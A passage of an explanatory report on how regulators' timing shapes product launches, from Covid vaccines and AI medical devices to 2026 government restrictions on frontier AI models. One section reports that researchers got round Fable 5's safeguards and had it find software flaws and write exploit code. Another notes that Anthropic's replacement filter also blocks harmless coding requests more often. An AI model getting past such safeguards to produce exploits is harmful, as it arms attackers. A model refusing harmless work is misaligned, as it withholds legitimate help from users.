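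During the 21-day review, the FDA was the binding constraint, because the companies had a finished trial, a buyer and several million doses. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, and matching that date would have saved nine days. Political pressure may have shortened the FDA's review by a few days. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, had predicted a decision within "days to a week" of the outside advisers' meeting, and it came the next day. Mezher recounts reports that the White House chief of staff had threatened the FDA commissioner's job, though the commissioner disputed them.

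Metaculus forecasters found the review much easier to predict than the trial. Their question about emergency authorisation opened the day before Pfizer applied, and their median forecast was five days late. In late October, less than two weeks before the trial result, another group of users gave only a 27% chance to an event that happened.

The other companies in Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, provide a further test because they dealt with the same regulator in the same emergency. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) shows that by the end of January 2021 the FDA had authorised two of the six vaccines, three more were in final trials, and the one from Sanofi and GSK had not started its final trial. Faster review could not help companies whose vaccines were not ready for it.

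### Which steps ran at the same time

Vaccine companies normally finish each stage before paying for the next, partly because the later stages are expensive and most candidates fail. In 2020 they overlapped the stages. GAO reports that at least half of the six companies began testing on people before completing some of the animal studies, and that every company in a final trial had started it before its first trial ended. One firm said it reviewed its second-stage data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Companies could also reuse safety data from earlier vaccines built with the same technology.

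The companies also manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and public money reduced the risk. By the end of 2020, the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Some of it paid directly for factories and trials, while purchase guarantees ensured a buyer. The government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each, with an option on 500 million more.

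The guarantee gave the companies a reason to make doses during the trial instead of after it, and 6.4 million were ready when the FDA authorised the vaccine. It did not make the vaccine work or shorten the FDA's review. Thompson writes that vaccine factories usually take about five years to build. If firms had waited for authorisation before preparing their factories, the speed of the three-week review would have mattered very little.

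The epidemic also shortened the trials, because a vaccine trial can't compare its two groups until enough participants fall ill. Pfizer's trial had counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, from which the FDA calculated an effectiveness of 95%. With a rare disease, a trial of the same size might take years to reach 170 cases. The result was also unusually clear. Experts in McDonnell and colleagues' interviews had expected a first vaccine to be about 61% effective on average, and it takes more cases to show that a weaker vaccine works.

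### Why earlier vaccines were a poor reference class

McDonnell and colleagues put the average development time of a simple vaccine at 3.3 years before human trials and 6.1 years in them. These 9.4 years include time spent raising money, reviewing each stage before starting the next and waiting for infections. In 2020 governments removed much of the time spent raising money, firms shortened the reviews between stages and the pandemic shortened the wait for infections. Kane and colleagues warned at the time that past vaccines might be a bad guide, so they asked experts instead. The experts' forecasts were much shorter than the historical times, but still too long.

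A better reference class would have been vaccines that researchers tested during an epidemic, with overlapping trials and existing technology. GAO mentions the Ebola vaccine, whose effectiveness researchers measured during an outbreak in Africa. This class has very few members, so it would have supported a wide range of dates that included late 2020, but not a confident forecast of late 2020. Urgency doesn't guarantee success either. Thompson points out that nearly 40 years of work had failed to produce an HIV vaccine.

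One objection is that we can learn little about ordinary products from an emergency. This is true of the legal route, because the FDA can issue an emergency authorisation only after the government declares an emergency, and only when no adequate approved alternative is available. A forecaster should therefore not expect a three-week review of a new hay fever vaccine.

But the split between trial and review does carry over. If a simple vaccine took the historical 9.4 years to finish its trials and then Thompson's full year to pass review, cutting the review to three weeks would save about 11 months out of more than ten years, or 9%. If anything, an ordinary product has less to gain from a faster review than the Covid-19 vaccines did, because its slow steps come before the application.

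### From the first doses to most adults

Health workers received the first shots on 14 December, three days after authorisation, but most people waited months. Fortune (2020) had reported in August that even a vaccine cleared in November would not reach the vast majority of Americans until spring or summer 2021 at the earliest. The forecast held up because it separated the vaccine's launch from its wide availability.

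Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses were available on time, but by 31 January companies had released only 63.7 million, 32% of the 200 million due by the end of March. GAO found too few factories able to fill vials, a shortage of trained staff, and waits of 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

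Even so, production beat the model's forecast. McDonnell and colleagues had expected that making enough doses for the world's 50 million medical staff would take until late 2021 or early 2022. That is 100 million doses at two each, and the United States alone had almost two-thirds of that number seven weeks after its first authorisation. Once doses became plentiful in the spring of 2021, people's unwillingness to be vaccinated became the limit. There was an early sign of this in Kane and colleagues' survey, where the median layperson gave a 59% chance that the first widely used vaccine would later need the FDA's most serious safety warning, compared with 30% for the median expert.

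### AI medical devices

Regulators can also move quickly on ordinary products. The FDA's list of medical devices that use AI grew from 1,451 entries in 2025 to 1,614 in its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 76% of the devices are for radiology.

The great majority came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA aims to decide on these clearances within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the firm, and many applicants need no new trial on patients. A device that has no predecessor but poses only modest risk can take a slower route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The FDA therefore moves quickly when a product resembles an existing one, and a forecaster can check early on whether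 a suitable predecessor exists.

The route helps less with products unlike anything on sale. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the devices on the list in September used generative AI, although many people already ask general chatbots medical questions. A forecaster who applied the list's growth to every kind of medical AI would miss the absence of generative AI.

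The FDA's list shows what firms may sell but gives little information about what hospitals use. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals told their trade association that they used predictive AI within their patient-record systems. Much of that software forecasts things like readmission and isn't on the list, so the figure doesn't measure device use.

Insurance claims give a narrower but firmer measure. In 2023, when the FDA's list had over 500 entries, researchers writing in NEJM AI examined 11 billion American claims and found that only two kinds of AI device had passed 10,000 claims since 2018. One assesses coronary artery disease and the other detects eye damage from diabetes. The count understates total use because it includes only devices with their own billing codes. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, generally pays the same for a scan whether or not software helped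 to read it, so a hospital usually has to cover the software's cost from savings or extra patients.

After a device is cleared, forecasters can watch whether insurers create a separate payment for it, which would give hospitals a new reason to buy it. A device that saves a great deal of staff time may spread without that payment.

### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. About 37,000 radiologists treated Medicare patients in 2023, and their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Ten years after Hinton's prediction, in November 2026, *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui,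 2026) still described a shortage of radiologists and rising numbers of scans. Hinton has admitted he was wrong about the jobs, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026).

The prediction has been more accurate about what AI could do than about employment. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and prioritise urgent scans, and some that draft an interpretation. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026), an opinion column, claims that nearly all radiologists use AI daily and that demand for them has risen by 26% since the prediction. The share who use a cleared device may well be lower. If the column is even roughly right, AI spread through the profession without shrinking it.

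Slow clearance cannot easily explain why radiologists' jobs survived, since the FDA had cleared more than 1,200 radiology devices. But most of those devices help a doctor who still signs the report, and the FDA could well be slower to clear software that reads scans without a doctor. To blame the regulator, a forecaster would need to find a case where a company had such software ready and the FDA refused it or delayed it for a long time.

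Other obstacles would remain even with a fast regulator. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, the people who position patients and run the scanners. Software that reads scans instantly would not fill those posts. If it made scans cheaper, doctors might order more of them, which would require more technologists.

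### What a quick approval predicts

A quick approval is a good guide to the launch date when the product, the staff and a buyer are ready, but a poor guide to when use will become widespread, as the gene therapies that won approval but reached hardly any patients also show. A forecaster who learns that an approval will come a year early should move the launch date forward by up to a year, but should move the date for widespread use only if the product would otherwise have been waiting for approval. For an AI device with no payment arrangement, the date for widespread use may not move at all.

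Speed is also a poor guide to whether a permission will last. An emergency authorisation ends when the government ends the emergency declaration, and the FDA can revoke it sooner. In March 2020 the agency authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid-19, then revoked the authorisation 79 days later because the drug was unlikely to work. The evidence for the drug was far weaker than the evidence for the vaccine, which came from a trial with tens of thousands of participants. A forecast of how many people will be using a product a year after a fast approval should therefore include the chance of withdrawal. That chance should be higher when the regulator saved time by requiring less evidence than when companies saved it by overlapping their work.

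## Record how governments have held back frontier AI so far

A government can also force a product off the market when no law required approval before its release. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 after three days on the market. Fable 5 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Outside China, governments have rarely made frontier models wait for formal approval. They have instead used privacy law, export law and informal requests, so forecasters have no application or decision dates to look up.

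For each restriction, the forecaster has to record the date, the legal basis, how long it lasted and what people could not use. They also need evidence of what the company would have done without government action, because developers often hold models back themselves. Rules on releasing a model belong in a separate list from rules on using one, such as laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals.

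### Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an emergency order barring OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It issued the order under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of one's data.

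The block affected determined users less than its legal scope suggests. Two economists tracked Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that the programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass internet blocks.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder step against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. New downloads stopped on 15 February and resumed 72 days later, on 28 April, but people who already had the app could keep using it. A forecaster who followed only new AI laws would have missed both cases.

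### China's filing system

China requires approval before launch, although the official term is "filing". Since 15 August 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer assembles at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. A May 2026 opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, describes how registration turned into licensing and gave the government a veto over the AI products its citizens can use.

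Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users on 16 March 2023. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, when the government issued its first approvals. The 168-day gap is an upper limit on the delay regulation caused, because Baidu improved the model in the meantime and the government did not publish the final rules until July.

The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, about 19 a month. A forecast that China would block generative AI would have been wrong, but so would one that ignored the wait. The rules apply only to services for the Chinese public, so they do not delay foreign users' access to Chinese models.

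### Late arrivals in the European Union

The EU has never required approval for a general chatbot, yet Europeans have often waited months for a product that people elsewhere could already use.

| Product | First public release elsewhere | EU release | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 308 |
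| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 |

The median gap is 134 days, but regulators did not cause all of it. In June 2023 Google told Ireland's privacy regulator that it meant to launch Bard in the EU that week. The regulator replied that Google had not given it enough information about data protection, and the launch came about a month later. The regulator accounts for roughly 30 of Bard's 114 days, and the other 84 came before Google was ready to launch in the EU. Apple blamed EU competition law for its delay, but it released support for several European languages on the same day as the EU launch, so translation may explain some of the 154 days.

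Some products have no EU release date to compare. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. When it released those models that September as part of Llama 3.2, the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require developers to get approval before releasing general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after its release. An amendment in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act.

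| Now applies from | Rules | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and exams | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 |

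The technical standards firms needed to comply with the Act's high-risk requirements were not ready in time. Unlike the delay to the FAA's drone rules, this delay favours deployment, because firms can use AI to screen job applicants for 16 months longer than planned without meeting those requirements. Forecasters therefore have to ask whether a delayed rule would have permitted or forbidden something.

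### The American order of 2 June 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. Four weeks later President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

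The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The test covers only hacking, so the order would not by itself cover a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon.

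The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, and general release comes later. A company may lose no time if it hands the model over while still running its own tests, because the government's access then overlaps with work that had to happen anyway. If it waits until the model is ready to ship, it could lose the full 30 days, plus however long the partners have exclusive access. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

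Officials came close to meeting the order's deadlines. The framework was due by 1 August, and the White House presented it to companies on 4 August. A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities was due by 2 July and opened in the week of 13 July. By contrast, the FAA's median delay on its 2012 drone tasks was 11 months. The comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, which had to publish its small-drone rule and answer comments, while the White House wrote its framework in private.

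### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter with an export-control directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers lost only the improvement over Opus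 4.8.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to work by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, attackers could still get these abilities from other models after the order. The government has not published its evidence.

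The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the legal basis is strained. Export rules can apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner. But a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but it had given up the category that would have covered them when it rescinded a Biden administration rule in May 2025.

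The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then, it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of the order's burdens therefore continued after access returned.

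A forecast that a model will be "released by 30 June" doesn't specify whether people will be able to use it on that date. Fable 5 had launched by then, but nobody could use it that day.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), published on 25 June, described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the normal way to release models and that it expected general release "in the coming weeks".

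The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light" on 7 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

This is the clearest case of a government delaying a finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that the company had planned an open launch for that day. The same three versions of the model reached the public two days after the reported clearance. The evidence for the planned date is Altman's own statement, but he made it on the day itself, so it was not a later excuse.

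### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare (Conner, 2026). He had made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress. He argues that although no single step amounts to a licence, officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. The government had forced Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to fear refusing. Because the rules are secret, the president could also favour one company over another, or one political party's access over another's. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

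The White House denies that companies need its permission to release models. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in July, adding that companies decide the timing and scope of releases. The order's text supports the official, and nobody has pointed to a legal penalty that OpenAI would have faced for refusing. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). An unnamed source also told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future early releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

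If approval means formal permission required by law, the government is right about GPT-5.6. It is wrong about Fable 5 between 12 and 30 June, when Anthropic could not have offered the model to foreigners without breaking the directive. For forecasting, the definition matters less than what would happen if a company refused a request, which neither case shows. Until a case does, it would be a mistake to assume that every frontier model has to wait for permission, or that none does.

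The framework's secrecy is a separate problem for forecasters. The leading companies accepted the framework at the meeting on 4 August, but Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. It was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October, so a developer outside the meeting could not tell whether its next model would cross the threshold.

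A new law could replace the private arrangement. On 23 July, members of the House introduced two rival bills that would give the government emergency authority over frontier models. One, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in the Commerce Department. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Forecasts made before the order of 12 June

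Few people had published forecasts that could be scored, with an event, a date and a probability. The best is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed on 10 June. Its median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction on an AI system's initial public release by 2028. The order against Anthropic did not count, but the 25 June request would, because GPT-5.6 had not launched, unless the question requires a legal order. If it counts, the restriction came 15 days after the survey closed. Spreading the 25% evenly over the months to the end of 2028 gives less than a 1% chance in any one month, so the experts would have been badly surprised.

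The other forecasts were arguments without probabilities. *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, recalled an argument its author had made earlier that month, that the executive order was really an involuntary approval system. The government restricted a model within ten days of the order, which supports that argument, although it used export law and not the order's voluntary framework.

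On 8 June the legal site Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt at a permitting system without plausible backing in statute. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days of negotiation, without a court ruling against them. That does not refute the legal argument, since the government denies having a permitting system and cited existing export powers. But the forecast assumed that someone would sue quickly. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated, and had its product back sooner than most lawsuits would end.

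The James Madison Institute warned in May that the White House could extract concessions from AI companies if it vetted their models before release. Anthropic's promises of 30 June look like such concessions, though the company says they partly continue nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Official denials predicted events less accurately. In early May, when journalists asked about possible executive orders, a White House official called the discussion "speculation", but the president signed one 28 days later.

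### Six restrictions compared

| Restriction | Legal basis | Dates | Days | What people could not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot, China | Filing rules | 16 March to 31 August 2023 | 168 at most | The service, except for invited users |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy order | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 28 | The whole service |
| Bard, EU | Privacy regulator's objection | Mid-June to 13 July 2023 | About 30 | The service in the EU |
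| DeepSeek, South Korea | Privacy regulator's action | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | 72 | New downloads |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | Export-control directive | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 | Both models, worldwide |
| GPT-5.6, US | Request | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 | The model, except for about 20 companies |

The median restriction lasted 29 days, and the only figure above three months is an upper limit. In four of the six cases, the restriction ended after the company changed its product or gave the regulator more information.

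The list contains only restrictions that ended, so it leaves out products that companies never release in a country, such as the Llama models that Meta withheld from the EU. These have no end date, and including them would extend the range. The two American cases are closer to one case than two because, like the SEC's repeated refusals of bitcoin funds, they are not fully independent.

### Delays the companies chose

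Developers held models back before governments asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse, and released it that November, 264 days later. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Fable 5, a model of the same class, became publicly available on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Anthropic's own caution therefore kept that level of ability from the public more than three times as long as the export controls did.

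That spring, it was already becoming harder to tell company limits from government ones. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, criticised the White House for making its own decisions about who could have dangerous AI capabilities, and correctly predicted that it would have to do so again. A forecaster can tell the two kinds of limit apart by asking who announced the limit and what the company said it would otherwise have done. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview as part of its own launch plan, while Altman called the limit on GPT-5.6 bad news.

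On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He also announced a pause, with no end date, in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

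The two pauses affect forecasts differently. A release pause delays any model that is otherwise finished. A six-week pretraining delay postpones the next model's release by the full six weeks only if the release date depends on when pretraining ends and the company can't make up the time later. Neither pause counts as a government restriction, because no government ordered it. Amodei also urged federal pauses in AI training, and if Congress or the president agreed, later delays of the same kind would count.

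### Prescriptions, therapy and legal advice

Even a model that anyone can use may be barred from certain jobs. Doctors, therapists and lawyers need licences, and each US state sets its own rules on which work is reserved for them.

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software renews prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Doctronic runs the trial under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax particular rules for a limited time, much as the FAA does with drone waivers. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software acts alone. In Congress, a bill from January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber nationwide. A forecaster who assumed that AI could not prescribe until that bill passed would have missed the launch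 in Utah. But the trial covers one state, and only drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, so it is weak evidence of when AI will start treatments across the country.

General chatbots already do much of the work around prescribing without anyone's approval. They explain what a drug does, warn about drug combinations and describe what a doctor would probably do next. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. But a pharmacist needs a valid prescription to hand over the pills, and Doctronic needed Utah's permission only to provide that prescription.

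Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. A similar Nevada law, passed two months earlier, also stops companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Ash, an app built for therapy, blocked users in Illinois. Another app, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and described it as a self-care tool.

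The Illinois law limits products sold as therapy much more than it limits the use of AI for emotional support. Someone in Chicago can still tell ChatGPT about a panic attack and get a sympathetic, structured reply. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers found that 1.9% of consumer messages to ChatGPT concerned relationships and personal reflection, which is nearly 50 million of the roughly 2.5 billion messages sent each day. Most of those conversations are not therapy, but some probably resemble it closely. Forecasters should specify whether they are predicting the use of therapy products or the use of AI for emotional support.

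Every US state forbids people without a licence to practise law, though the definition of practice varies. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have its software coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan after state bar officials threatened prosecution. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000 to settle federal charges that it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the software worked as well as a human lawyer.

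People may represent themselves in court, however, and they can ask a general chatbot to draft the complaint, find the relevant statute and suggest a reply to the other side. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage rules have barred customers from using its services to give tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional, but ChatGPT still answers such questions. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, claiming that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman reopen a case she had already settled. A ruling against OpenAI would be the first sign that the licensing rules apply to general chatbots as well as to products sold as lawyers.

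## Build the forecast for frontier AI

Most published forecasts of AI's economic effects include a guess about regulators, and the best-known guesses contradict one another. Nearly all of them were made before the American restrictions of June 2026, so a forecaster can check them against later events. Few include a date and a probability, so the forecaster has to work out what each one predicts and what would show that it is wrong.

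### Is AI already illegal?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives regulation the largest role in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023), arguing that AI "is already illegal for most of the economy" and so cannot cause mass unemployment. His evidence is a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors. Prices have fallen where companies are free to use technology to cut costs, as with televisions, but risen in education, health care and housing, where he blames licensing, cartels and government price-setting for keeping innovation out.

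A second step strengthens the argument. When technology makes unregulated products cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so the regulated sectors grow as a share of the economy. Progress in the sectors where the law allows AI would therefore increase the share of the economy where it is restricted. If this is right, better models would do little to bring forward a forecast of AI's total effect.

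But the Baumol effect explains the price chart equally well. Haircuts and nursing take about as much labour as they used to, while wages in these jobs rise with productivity elsewhere in the economy, so the services become more expensive even where nobody regulates them. If Andreessen is right, repealing a licensing law would bring AI in and push prices down, but if the Baumol effect is the cause, prices will keep rising until the technology can do the work.

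Data on use count against Andreessen's literal claim. Generative AI assisted 9.7% of work hours in American finance and insurance in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 6.3% for all workers (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). Finance is among the most heavily regulated industries, although Andreessen does not name it. The finance figure is noisy (11.0% a quarter earlier and 7.0% a year earlier) but has stayed above the average.

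In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed American workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did, and which they did with generative AI (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations but 70% in only one out of six, and no single task exceeded 70%. People who do the same task mostly work under the same laws, so if the law were the main obstacle, most of them would use AI where it is legal and hardly any where it is not. Instead, use differs widely among people doing nearly identical work. Regulation could still explain part of this variation, because employers' own rules also differ and some of those exist because of the law.

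Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may hold back AI in work involving care or safety, and that compliance and privacy rules may explain why clerical workers use it less than predicted from their tasks. They did not measure either effect, and they give modest technology skills as another possible explanation for the lower use among clerical workers.

A narrower version of Andreessen's claim holds. Licensing laws stop companies from selling AI as a therapist in Illinois, or as a lawyer anywhere in the United States. These laws restrict replacing licensed workers much more than helping them, and his argument about unemployment depends on replacement. His assumption therefore suits forecasts of AI working alone in licensed jobs, but not forecasts of how many people use AI.

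### Slow diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They attribute much less of the delay to the law, because they think it often enforces limits that safety would require anyway. Prospect, a British magazine, summarises two of their examples. Software meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has often failed in hospitals. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

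Narayanan adds in his slides on the essay that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. Each product needs its own trial in the place where people will use it, which is a reason to expect delay even if models improve quickly. The 2026 robotaxi record fits this well. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a driver when construction zones exposed a fault that took them off the freeways.

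The rapid uptake of chatbots is weak evidence against deployment bottlenecks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53% of the population took up generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of American workers had used AI at work for at least one of 11 listed tasks by March 2026. But a worker who tried a chatbot once for one of those tasks counts towards the 55% while adding almost nothing to the share of work hours spent using AI, which is still 6.3%.

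The comparison with past technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* is easier to dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that it moves from "AI's effects will arrive gradually" to "AI resembles past technologies", which does not follow. Electricity spread slowly because factories had to be rebuilt around it, whereas a company can give every employee a better model overnight. The essay's examples of sepsis software and cars support slow diffusion in hospitals and on roads, but they are weaker evidence about writing, programming and analysis, which need little new equipment and where people can check the results before using them.

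Tawil, in a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs, sorts the leading commentators by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably. Andreessen, who thinks regulation blocks almost everything, is in the group that expects this within five to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor are in the group that expects it to take longer. If a state lets AI do a licensed job alone, Andreessen should expect rapid use and falling prices, while Narayanan and Kapoor should expect careful firms to hold back or accidents to follow.

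### Arms control or nuclear power

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century, and think regulation is unlikely to prevent it.

Training the largest models requires enormous amounts of computing hardware, which governments can find and control, so they could restrict large training runs. They could also ban AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless a human supervises it, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers run short of data. A visible disaster could create the political will for these measures.

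They answer that the incentives to evade or abandon such rules would be huge and that the rules would get harder to enforce. They suggest that restrictions on training runs above about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would be enforceable for some time, but they cite estimates that better software halves the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. After ten years, a developer could match a run of that size with about 180 times less computation at the slower rate, or about 10,000 times less at the faster rate. A limit that at first caught only the largest companies would then have to cover thousands of smaller developers.

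They compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power because a country that gives up the strongest weapons or the strongest AI may fall behind a rival, whereas over-regulating power stations loses it some cheap electricity. Arms control has happened but has not prevented proliferation. They also cite England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

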